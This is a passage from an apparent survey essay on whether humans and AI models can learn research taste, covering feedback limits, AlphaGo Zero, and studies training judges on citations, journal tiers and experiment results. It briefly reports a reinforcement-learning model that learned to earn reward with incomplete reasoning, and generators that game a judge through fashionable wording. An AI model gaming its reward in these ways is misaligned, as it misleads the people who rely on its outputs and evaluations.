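Research outcomes can mislead in several ways. A supervisor who gives a favourite project the best student and the newest equipment makes it more likely to succeed, and may then take its success as proof of good taste. A new method can also change what is feasible, which makes a scientist's earlier experience a less reliable guide.

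Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever went badly before. Suppose 200 researchers each try a technique that works half the time. About 100 fail on the first attempt, give it up and keep believing it doesn't work. The other 100 keep using it and gradually learn its true success rate. Researchers therefore correct a first impression only if it was too good.

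Research decisions range from fairly kind to very wicked:

| Decision | Usual wait for a result | What the researcher never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the cause of a bug | Minutes | Very little |
| Following up an anomaly | Days to months | Which of the ignored anomalies were real |
| Dropping a line of work | Months, if a rival continues it | What more work would have achieved |
| Choosing a problem | Years | How the rejected problems would have gone |

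### Why one career is too short

Suppose a researcher has two habits for choosing problems, such as following up surprises from earlier work and taking on questions that colleagues suggest. Projects succeed 20% of the time under one habit and 30% under the other. By the usual standards, a comparison should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist (its significance level). The number of projects needed under each habit is then roughly

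*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards. The next bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the difference between the habits.

The researcher therefore needs about 580 projects in all. A programmer who tests twenty hunches about bugs each working day would reach that number in six weeks, but a scientist who starts a dozen major projects in a career would need 48 careers. If the scientist splits those dozen projects evenly between the two habits, the better habit comes out ahead only 53% of the time. The two tie 25% of the time, and the worse one comes out ahead in the rest.

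A researcher can reasonably act on weaker evidence than this. The head of a large laboratory might see 150 projects through, 75 under each habit. The difference would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time, but favouring the habit with more successes would be right about 92% of the time. However, this requires keeping count, comparing only two habits and knowing which projects succeeded. In practice, people choose problems for several reasons at once and may never agree on what counted as a success.

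Large differences show up much sooner. About 20 projects under each habit would be enough to tell a 20% success rate from a 60% one. But when success is rare, telling a 2% rate from a 3% one would take about 3,800 projects under each habit, which makes it hard to learn from experience how to make major discoveries.

So either researchers learn their taste in problems mainly from something other than their own results, or much of it is untested. Young (2026), who writes about learning, argues that practice and feedback probably play only a supporting role. Young suggests that students in a leading laboratory see how their adviser reacts to ideas and experiments, and come to react the same way. Young has met writers who showed good taste within a year of starting, long before feedback could have taught them much.

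This may explain how taste passes from one person to another, but not how anyone found out that it was good. Students could pick up a superstition from their adviser the same way. Laboratories with bad taste may lose funding and students, which would remove some bad habits over the generations. But funding depends on the community's judgment, so a habit can also survive because it is fashionable.

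NIH reviewers' scores predicted citations slightly, so choosing a problem is not pure guesswork. Where patterns are this weak, simple formulas often predict better than experts because they apply the same weights to the evidence every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, in which formulas did better than people in about half the studies and worse in only eight. But a formula requires a reliable measure of success and many similar past cases, which are both scarce in original research.

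### Getting more results

Researchers can get feedback about a hundred times faster from a one-week pilot study than from a two-year project. But suppose pilots succeed for 80% of the projects that would have worked and 20% of those that would not. Pilots would then succeed 32% of the time under one habit and 38% under the other. Detecting this smaller difference would take about 990 pilots under each habit, or 38 years of weekly pilots in total.

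Pilots can therefore reveal a modest difference in taste only if they are very quick or very accurate. They also favour problems that show promise within a week. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, small tests led the agents to drop their most ambitious ideas.

Researchers can also learn from projects they did not run. For each new project in their department, they could record which of the two habits would have led them to choose it. If the department finishes 200 projects a year, collecting 580 results would take about three years. As with decision records, the forecasts have to be written before the results are known. This method gives no information about problems that everyone in the department rejected, and a problem that suited a colleague might not have suited the forecaster.

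Simulations can supply other experience that ordinary work lacks. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched the outcomes of a chance process one after another, then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong. A researcher could watch a thousand simulated studies with twenty participants each and see how many miss a real effect. In a simulation, the researcher can find out whether the effect exists, which actual studies often leave unclear.

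Developers can run many copies of an AI model at once and use all of their results to train a single model. Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent six days and $3,000. At that rate, 580 projects run in parallel would take six days and cost about $1.7 million, and someone would then have to judge 580 papers.

Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas. Suppose copies work in groups of twenty, each group follows one habit, and results within a group correlate at 0.1 because the copies share some lucky or unlucky assumption. The comparison then needs 2.9 times as many projects (1 + 19 × 0.1) as it would if the results were independent. Developers could avoid most of this problem by having every group try both habits. But if nobody can tell for ten years whether a line of research was worthwhile, running a million copies will not bring the answer any sooner.

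### Finding cues that nobody recorded

More results do not help if the learner sees nothing that distinguishes good projects from bad ones. In the earlier example of an expert with a hidden cue, a model that learned how every project turned out would still be right only half the time.

A learner does better if it can look for its own cues. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Interviewers took them through particular cases and identified a range of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

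The nurses could look at anything about the baby, and later tests presumably showed them when they had been right. A model trained on the babies' charts and the same test results could have every outcome but none of the cues the nurses used. Outcomes can show which of the available cues are useful, but a model can't learn from the nurses' cues unless someone includes them in its data.

An experimenter can also create information that observation alone would not provide. The typhoid doctor could have discovered his mistake by washing his hands before examining half his patients. A researcher who suspects a dead end can design a test that only a promising project would pass. A learner that chooses its own tests also finds out which tests are informative, which it could not learn from a fixed set of records.

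### How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

A learner can experiment any number of times in the board game Go. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game from its rules alone by playing against itself.

Its neural network took a position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before every move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. This search usually picked better moves than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves the search had favoured and to predict the game's eventual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

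Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games between strong human players. It started out better than the self-taught network and remained better at predicting experts' moves. But the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win professional games, and within 24 hours of training it was beating the human-trained one. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100 games to 0.

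AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human opening sequences, then shifted toward some that people did not play. It mastered ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn early, only late in its training. Because it developed its skill differently from people, how often its moves matched those of experts was a poor measure of how well it played.

### How far research resembles a game

AlphaGo Zero had exact rules, a clear winner, unlimited new games and an opponent of its own strength. A biologist studying a disease cannot simulate it from exact rules and may not know for years whether an approach has worked.

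Mathematics comes much closer when people write proofs in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. An AI model can try a step, find out almost immediately whether it is valid, and try another.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes how quickly models have improved at mathematics. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve a famous mathematical challenge, the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Models have improved most at the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples, and less at coming up with new theories.

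The proof checker Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that the step is useful or that the theorem is worth proving. Mathematicians chose the Millennium Prize problems, so a model's solution to one would show what models can do when given a good problem with a checkable answer, but not whether they could have chosen the problem.

Patel quotes a similar doubt from Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI models can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that models solved the Navier–Stokes problem without this ability. He also thinks AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians prove theorems largely to understand something, whereas AI companies mainly want training methods that work, even if nobody knows why.

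AI research also has some quick measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A researcher can test an idea on a small model and see whether the score improves, though the improvement may disappear in a larger one. AI may therefore be one of the easier fields for learning research judgement, and training that works there may not work in biology.

### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

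Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Whether it can teach broader research judgement depends partly on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks without a definite answer.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They point out that expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in the study Kapoor co-wrote with Kirgis and colleagues. Those rejections suggest a gap, but two papers from one period cannot show that it is growing.

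Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

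Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that skill does carry over from one field to another. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the models are now useful in many other fields. But he says that GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems, cannot do the work of his video editor.

Patel also discusses an objection from Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model can improve on without gaming it. Patel suggests measures of general ability, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. These could show whether a model is becoming more capable overall, but a researcher choosing between two projects would still need a way to compare them.

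Both sides could be right about the trend. Training on checkable tasks might improve open-ended work but improve checkable work faster, so the gap would grow even though skill carries over. METR's results cannot show how much carries over, because companies change many things between one model and the next. A better test would take copies of one model and vary only how much they train on checkable problems. Experts who did not know which copy was which could then judge the research questions each one proposed.

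Skill at choosing problems will probably carry over less than the other research skills. While working on a single proof, a model may abandon dozens of approaches and investigate several results that look wrong, and the outcome gives it some feedback on those decisions. But the developer has usually chosen the problem, so the model never has to turn one down, and its success or failure doesn't show whether it would have chosen well. Developers could let models choose their own problems during training, but would then need a way to score the choices.

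## Training models on how past research fared

One way to score a model's choice of research problems is to train a second model on records of how earlier research fared. Some records show how other researchers judged the work, such as citations and journal acceptance, and anyone can look these up for millions of papers. Records of real outcomes, such as which of two methods did better in an experiment, are much harder to collect.

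### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as a measure of how the research community judged a paper. They formed 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints dated 2024 or earlier. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations than the other. Without this matching, a model could do well just by picking older papers, which have had longer to collect citations.

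They then trained language models to act as judges. A judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks the paper it predicts has more citations. They used reinforcement learning, in which the judge answers each question several times and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

To test the judge, the team asked it about each pair twice, swapping the order of the papers, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero. The best judge, built on the mid-sized open model Qwen3-30B, got 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs right, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 81.6% without special training, so the training mainly let a smaller model match a leading one.

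The judge did just as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended (83.1%, up from 71.7%). To test whether its skill carried over to other fields, the team trained another version only on computer science. Its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% for the version trained on all fields. In mathematics and the remaining fields, training on computer science alone also gave between a third and just over half of the improvement from training on all fields.

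Training on citations also made the judge better at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher, and which of two papers had attracted more attention online. It evidently learned something general about what researchers like. But review scores and online attention, like citations, reflect people's judgments of papers, so the results do not show that those judgments are right.

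A judge could predict citations by recognising famous authors' work or popular topics. The team tested for these shortcuts with pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so neither shortcut explains all of the improvement.

### A generator trained to please the judge

Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of their judge as the reward model for an idea generator, which means they trained the generator to write ideas that the judge scores highly. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes several follow-up ideas, each with its own title and abstract. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the generator writes eight ideas and one beats five of the other seven,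 that idea's reward is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which of two ideas had more potential impact. The trained generator's idea won the vote over the untrained generator's 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting paper came from later in 2025.

Much of this improvement did not depend on citations. When the team trained a generator with the same small model as the judge, but did not train the judge on citations, the generator's ideas still won 73.0% of the time (70.5% for the later papers). Training a generator against almost any language model apparently leads other language models to rate its ideas higher. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 for the later papers.

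Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. The judge was also trained on abstracts of finished papers, which usually report results. A generator can make work that nobody has done sound successful in an abstract.

### Fine-tuning on journal tiers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, instead judged research by the standing of the journal that published it. For each of eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, authors and journal. Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned several models, which means they trained existing models further on a smaller set of examples. Each example was a pitch followed by one word, the tier of the article's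 journal. There were between 2,094 examples (sociology) and 5,593 (economics) per field.

The test used articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). The models' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy. They averaged 94.6% on the tenth of pitches where their confidence was highest.

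In management, the team also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members, along with 11 leading language models:

| Who or what judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Leading language models, on average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, on average | 36.2% |
| Best of the leading language models | 38.8% |
| Majority of experts, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
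| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

This comparison probably makes the experts and the general models look worse than they are. The experts rated the quality of each idea, but their ratings were scored against the tier of the journal that published it. An expert who rated an idea as weak would be marked wrong if it had appeared in a top journal. The experts also agreed more about the order of the pitches than about the boundaries between tiers.

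The general models likewise seem to have had more trouble with the boundaries between tiers than with ranking the pitches. Six of the 11 never called a pitch "limited", and one put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When picking the better of two pitches, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, from 76.0% to 84.3% on this task, a much smaller gain than on the four-tier task.

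### Why plain fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning

Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the management data. The model wrote out its reasoning before naming a tier. The reward was 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for an adjacent tier and 0 for any other. It was also 0 if the reasoning pointed to a different tier from the answer. The model scored 40.3%, well below all four fine-tuned models (55.0% to 59.2%).

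They suggest that this kind of judgement is tacit, so a model learns it better from examples than by reasoning in words. They cite psychological research in which people made worse choices when they had to explain them. In line with this, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse across the eight fields when it reasoned at length (31.2%) than when it answered immediately (32.3%).

There are also more ordinary explanations. Fine-tuning shows the model the right answer for every example, whereas reinforcement learning only scores the model's own attempts, so a model that never tries "limited" cannot learn when that answer is right. The partial credit may have made this worse by favoring the middle tiers. If all four tiers are equally common, a guess made with no information about the pitch scores 0.40 on average if it names a middle tier (0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3), but only 0.325 if it names the top or bottom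 one.

Tong and colleagues' judge shows that reinforcement learning can work on verdicts, but they had about 160 times as many examples as Gong and colleagues, who tried reinforcement learning in one field with one set of rewards.

### Whether the model learns quality or what journals like

The fine-tuned models may have learned only which journals publish which topics. Gong and colleagues argue that the models could not have relied on surface cues, because the same models scored close to chance before fine-tuning. But nobody had shown the models which topics went with which tier before fine-tuning, and they could have learned this from the examples.

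The journal lists make this a serious concern. In psychology, the field with the highest accuracy, a model could place many of the pitches correctly from the topic alone. The "strong" tier includes a journal of research methods, the "fair" tier includes two journals on happiness and positive psychology, and the "limited" tier includes journals on pregnancy and infancy, religion, and people's relationship with nature.

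The results for economics fit the objection too:

| Tier | Examples of journals | Share of the tier's pitches the model found | Share of its answers for this tier that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica* | 46% | 64% |
| Strong | *Economic Journal*, *Journal of Public Economics* | 78% | 48% |
| Fair | *Journal of Economic History*, *European Journal of Health Economics* | 74% | 97% |
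| Limited | *Agricultural Economics*, *Journal of Cultural Economics* | 80% | 91% |

The model was almost always right when it predicted one of the lower tiers, which contain many specialised journals. It was much less reliable at separating the top two tiers, which cover a similar range of topics. A model that had learned only the topics would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that this one did, because good ideas may also be hard to tell from excellent ones.

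Two other tests leave open whether the models learned what makes a good idea. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still scored 49.2% in management, down from 55.0%, when the pitches were cut to 40–60 words. That rules out heavy reliance on polished wording, but even a short pitch reveals its topic. Models trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% on the other seven fields, and a general sense of quality should have carried over better.

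Gong and colleagues noticed this shortcut in a related case. When they described the tiers to general models by naming lists of journals, the models often reasoned about which journals would suit a pitch's topic and style, so the team left that version out of its main comparison. A better test of the fine-tuned models would use pitches on the same topic from journals in different tiers, much as Tong and colleagues did with citations.

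Gong and colleagues say their result makes Collins's collective tacit knowledge accessible to computers. This is partly right even if the objection is correct, because knowing what a field's best journals will accept is also collective knowledge. But researchers also have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and a model could predict what those journals will accept while being bad at judging ideas.

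### What citations and journal tiers measure

Gong and colleagues argue that journal tier is a better signal than citations, because citations take years to build up and depend partly on the journal's prestige and on who knows the authors. An editor's decision is at least a judgement made at the time.

Journal tier is also a flawed measure of an idea's quality, because editors judge the whole paper, including the results and the writing, while the model is given only the idea. A modest idea that was carried out very well can reach a top journal, and the model then learns to rate the idea as excellent. Gong and colleagues warn that a model may inherit journals' documented preference for incremental work over novel work.

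Neither measure depends directly on whether the work was right. Many physicists wrote papers about OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos before the team found the badly connected cable, and every citation would have counted in the result's favour. Reviewers often disagree, but this is less of a problem because their independent errors largely average out over thousands of decisions. The average still reflects any preferences that most reviewers share.

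### Showing the future to the teacher only

Later evidence can improve training, but a model that relies on it will be useless for judging new proposals. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, deal with this by giving later evidence to a teacher and hiding it from the student. They worked mainly on quantum research, and reconstructed what a proposal for each published project might have looked like before the work began. Training repeats four steps:

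1. The student, a language model, scores proposals from 0 to 3 on six criteria, such as novelty and importance. It sees only each proposal and the literature of the time.
2. A program compares these scores with reference scores that a language model assigned using later evidence, and picks out the student's worst mistakes.
3. The teacher, another language model, sees how the research turned out, including its results, its citations and what other researchers wrote about it. It uses this to work out why the student went wrong and to revise the student's written instructions.
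4. A check rejects any instruction that gives away how a particular project turned out. The rest take effect only if they improve the student's scores on other proposals.

For example, the teacher might find that the student scored a proposal high for novelty because the proposal claimed to be new, though later evidence showed it was not. The teacher could then instruct the student to require more support for such claims, which the student can do without seeing the later evidence. Training changes only the instructions, not the model itself, so people can read what the student learned.

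The same four steps then teach the student to predict which of two proposals researchers in general would prefer. The signal is mixed because the later evidence includes both real outcomes and verdicts. Language models turned that evidence into the reference answers, so the student may be learning those models' opinions of how the research went.

To find out how much the later evidence helped, the team ran the same procedure with a teacher who could not see it:

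| Training | Average error on the six criteria (0 to 3 scale) | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.292 | 56.7% |
| Teacher sees only the proposal | 0.242 | 53.3% |
| Teacher also sees later evidence | 0.233 | 66.7% |

Revising the instructions, even without later evidence, produced most of the improvement on the six criteria. Later evidence helped more with predicting preferences. But every preference score Fan and colleagues report is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests the test had about 30 pairs. If so, later evidence helped the student get only four more answers right.

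Fan and colleagues then fitted the system to seven quantum researchers. Each compared 15 pairs of proposals to train the system and 10 more to test it. The system starts with weights on the six criteria that reflect researchers in general, then uses that researcher's choices to adjust the weights and add rules for preferences that depend on context.

The system predicted 69.3% of the test comparisons correctly, with more weight given to choices the researchers were confident about. The best competing method scored 64.2%, and a model that simply had the 15 comparisons in its prompt scored 47.9%. But the system already scored 68.0% before it was fitted to the individual researchers, so the fitting improved its predictions by only about one of the 70 test comparisons.

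The gain was larger with a smaller underlying model, from 53.8% with no comparisons to 61.3% with 15, although the figure was higher with 13. The researchers' tastes probably do differ, since two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs, but 15 comparisons seem too few to learn much about one person's taste.

In a separate trial, 20 researchers from several fields explored proposals the system ranked for them. When the system and a simpler method ranked proposals differently, the researchers engaged more with the system's choice 68% of the time, not counting ties. They may have found those proposals more interesting, but the trial did not test whether the proposals were better.

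### Predicting which idea works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods, each pair taken from an AI paper that reported how both performed on the same benchmarks (standard tests). The method that won on more benchmarks counted as the better idea. The team also gave the model a tool for finding and summarising relevant earlier papers.

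The system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, where an answer counted only if it stayed the same when the pair's order was switched. GPT-4.1 with the same search tool but no fine-tuning got about 52%. The team also asked 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 pairs, with five people voting on each. The vote was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. Counting only the specialist who had done best on each topic raised the specialists' score to 27.

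Papers usually present a new method that beats older ones, so a model could do well by picking whichever idea looks newer. The team tested for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it either. It did slightly favour longer descriptions and more specialised ideas.

The hardest test used unpublished ideas. Researchers had implemented 35 of them for an earlier study, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat the standard method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

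*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark results. After fine-tuning, a small open model correctly predicted which idea performed better in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

Both teams compared training a model on results alone with training it to reason first. Wen and colleagues' model scored 77.0% when they trained it only on which idea had won, but 48.0% when they also trained it on its own explanations. Mule and colleagues' best reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning, reached 71.35%. When they tried reinforcement learning without first showing the model examples of good reasoning, it learned to earn reward with incomplete reasoning.

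Plain fine-tuning did better in management, and also at predicting which method won on a benchmark. Gong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning suits tasks where answers can be checked, and that examples work better where they cannot, but benchmark results are easy to check. The difficulty may be that the reasons an idea will work are hard to put into words before anyone has tried it. Mule and colleagues' reasoning model at least gives researchers reasons to examine and dispute, which may be worth losing a few points of accuracy.

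### Learning from experiments that someone runs

A team that runs the experiments itself can include the failures that papers leave out.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and ran each changed program. To balance good and bad results, they asked for half the changes to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five leading models with no special training then predicted each new score.

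The best of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues estimate that a team that always ran the change such a model ranked highest would get, on average, √0.49, or 70%, of the improvement it would get if it knew the best change in advance. All five models underestimated large effects, and Opus 5.5 typically predicted a change about 60% as large as the real one.

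In 2025 Wen and colleagues found that general models did no better than chance at comparing ideas, so newer models may have learned some of this judgement in ordinary training. But the tasks differ, and a change meant to make a program worse is probably easier to spot than the weaker of two genuine attempts to improve it.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trains an idea generator on experimental results. An automated system turns each idea into code and runs it, and the result becomes the reward. Reinforcement learning raised the average quality of the ideas but not that of the best ones, because the generator converged on simple ideas that worked reliably.

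Training a model on real outcomes can make it cautious, much as training on citations does, unless the developer rewards the best result in a batch rather than the average. Suppose one kind of idea always improves a score by 1 point, and another improves it by 8 points one time in ten and otherwise does nothing. The second kind averages 0.8 points, so rewarding the average favours the first. But a laboratory needs only one 8-point improvement, and if it tried twenty ideas of the second kind, it would have an 88% chance of getting at least one.

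### Fashion and the ideas nobody tried

A judge trained on verdicts can be useful for choosing among existing ideas even if it partly rewards fashion. Suppose its score is the sum of an idea's merit and how fashionable it is, and that the two vary equally and independently. If a laboratory picks the top-scoring idea out of 100, its merit will on average be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. With a judge that scored only merit, the average would be 2.5.

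Training a generator against the same judge is riskier, because the generator can change its ideas to score higher. Moving to a popular topic or using the right vocabulary is usually easier than producing a better idea, so as training goes on, more of the improvement in score is likely to come from topic and wording. Tong and colleagues' generator also starts from papers that are already highly cited, which keeps it close to popular topics.

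Fashions and standards also change. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from 2025 onwards. It scored 46.7%, against 58.3% for the same type of model trained on recent articles, and it rated about 50% too many pitches "exceptional". Gong's team thinks this is because the top journals have become harder to get into. Retraining on newer verdicts would fix that, but if many researchers used the model to choose their projects, they could write more papers on the topics it rated highly and cite each other, and the next round of training data would then seem to confirm its ratings.

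Published work also leaves out ideas that nobody tried. Even a "limited" pitch in Gong and colleagues' data comes from a project that researchers thought worth finishing and editors thought worth publishing. Wen and colleagues' data have the same gap, although they record real outcomes. When a judge model trained on such data rejects an unusual idea, it is extrapolating from the most similar published ideas. Testing it on more published papers will not show whether it extrapolates well.

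Someone could check the judge's rejections by carrying out a random sample of the rejected ideas. The unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used took an average of 103 hours each, and at that rate 50 rejected ideas would take one person about two and a half years. In machine learning, where experiments are programs, AI agents could do this with much less human time.

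## Testing for research judgement

Predicting how published ideas fared is only part of research judgement. Researchers have tested models' judgement more directly by comparing the models' preferences with experts', their proposals with what a field published next, their suggested next steps with a researcher's own, and their projects' results with what people achieved.

The results of tests of research judgement seem inconsistent. In 2026 the best models were barely better than guessing at picking the research proposals that experts preferred, proposed next steps that beat the researcher's own 64% of the time, and wrote papers that experts firmly rejected. Much of the inconsistency comes from how the testers chose the human work for comparison.

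### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Most of the questions came from real proposals by safety researchers. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then judged the generated proposals.

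Four of the ten read each set of three proposals. They worked alone at first, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and reporting whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. Then they split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about an hour per five questions, and revised their answers. The two pairs did not confer, so the team could check each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair:

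| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% only when the team let them talk and then kept only the preferences they held with strong confidence. Discussion alone left agreement at 49%, and the confidence filter alone raised it to 59%. Talking may have helped researchers find out when they had good reason to be confident, but the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so the difference between 59% and 68% could be chance.

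The recorded discussions suggest why these ten experts disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. In another 23% they had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations, which an experiment might settle. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently.

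For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166, and this left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers in the other discussion pair favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which is the team's estimate of how well an expert would do. In most of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, so for this estimate the team often had to compare one person's score for one proposal with someone else's score for the other.

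The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, and only Fable 5 scored above that range, by a narrow margin. If all 19 models guessed independently, there would be nearly a 40% chance that at least one would score above that range. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time, which is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky.

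Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

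The 77% figure overstates how much experts agree, because the team removed the pairs on which people were unsure. The test may also be unusually hard for models. Opus 4.6 screened the proposals in several rounds before any researcher saw them, which probably removed those with weaknesses that a Claude model could easily detect. General models do much better at predicting citations, where nobody has done this kind of screening. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right.

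### Agreement with what a field did next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged research proposals against a field's later papers. They collected the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had six language models search it and write more than 90,000 proposals in total. They then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that researchers in those areas released between January and August 2026.

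The overlap between a proposal and a paper was the number of sources that both cited divided by the number that at least one of them cited. If each cites 20 sources and they share 5, the overlap is 5/35, or 14%. Each proposal's largest overlap with any paper was averaged over all proposals to get *a*, and each paper's largest overlap with any proposal was averaged over all papers to get *b*. The final score was 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is high only if *a* and *b* are both high. A model that wrote hundreds of proposals all resembling one popular paper might have an *a* of 20% but a *b* of only 2%, for a score below 4%.

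To allow ideas to be compared, a language model summarised every abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and checked whether any of them matched under each heading. Rarer matches count for more. In machine learning systems, the study of how to train and run models efficiently, 43% of the 2026 papers shared a motivation with another 2026 paper, but only 4% shared an approach. In that field, matching an approach therefore counts nearly four times as much as matching a motivation.

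Researchers in the same field mostly do different things, so even a set of excellent proposals would score far below 100%. Zhong and colleagues therefore scored the 2026 papers against each other to get a human baseline, which was 16–21% for citations and 11–14% for ideas, depending on the area. On average, the models reached 26% of this baseline for citations and 18% for ideas. Their average raw score for ideas was about 2%.

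Most sets had only 300 proposals to match against thousands of papers, but sets up to 17 times larger did only slightly better. The comparison also favours people because someone writing in July 2026 could respond to work from that spring, which the models could not search. Four of the six models might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training, but they still did worse than the two older models, reaching about 14% of the human level for ideas compared with 26%.

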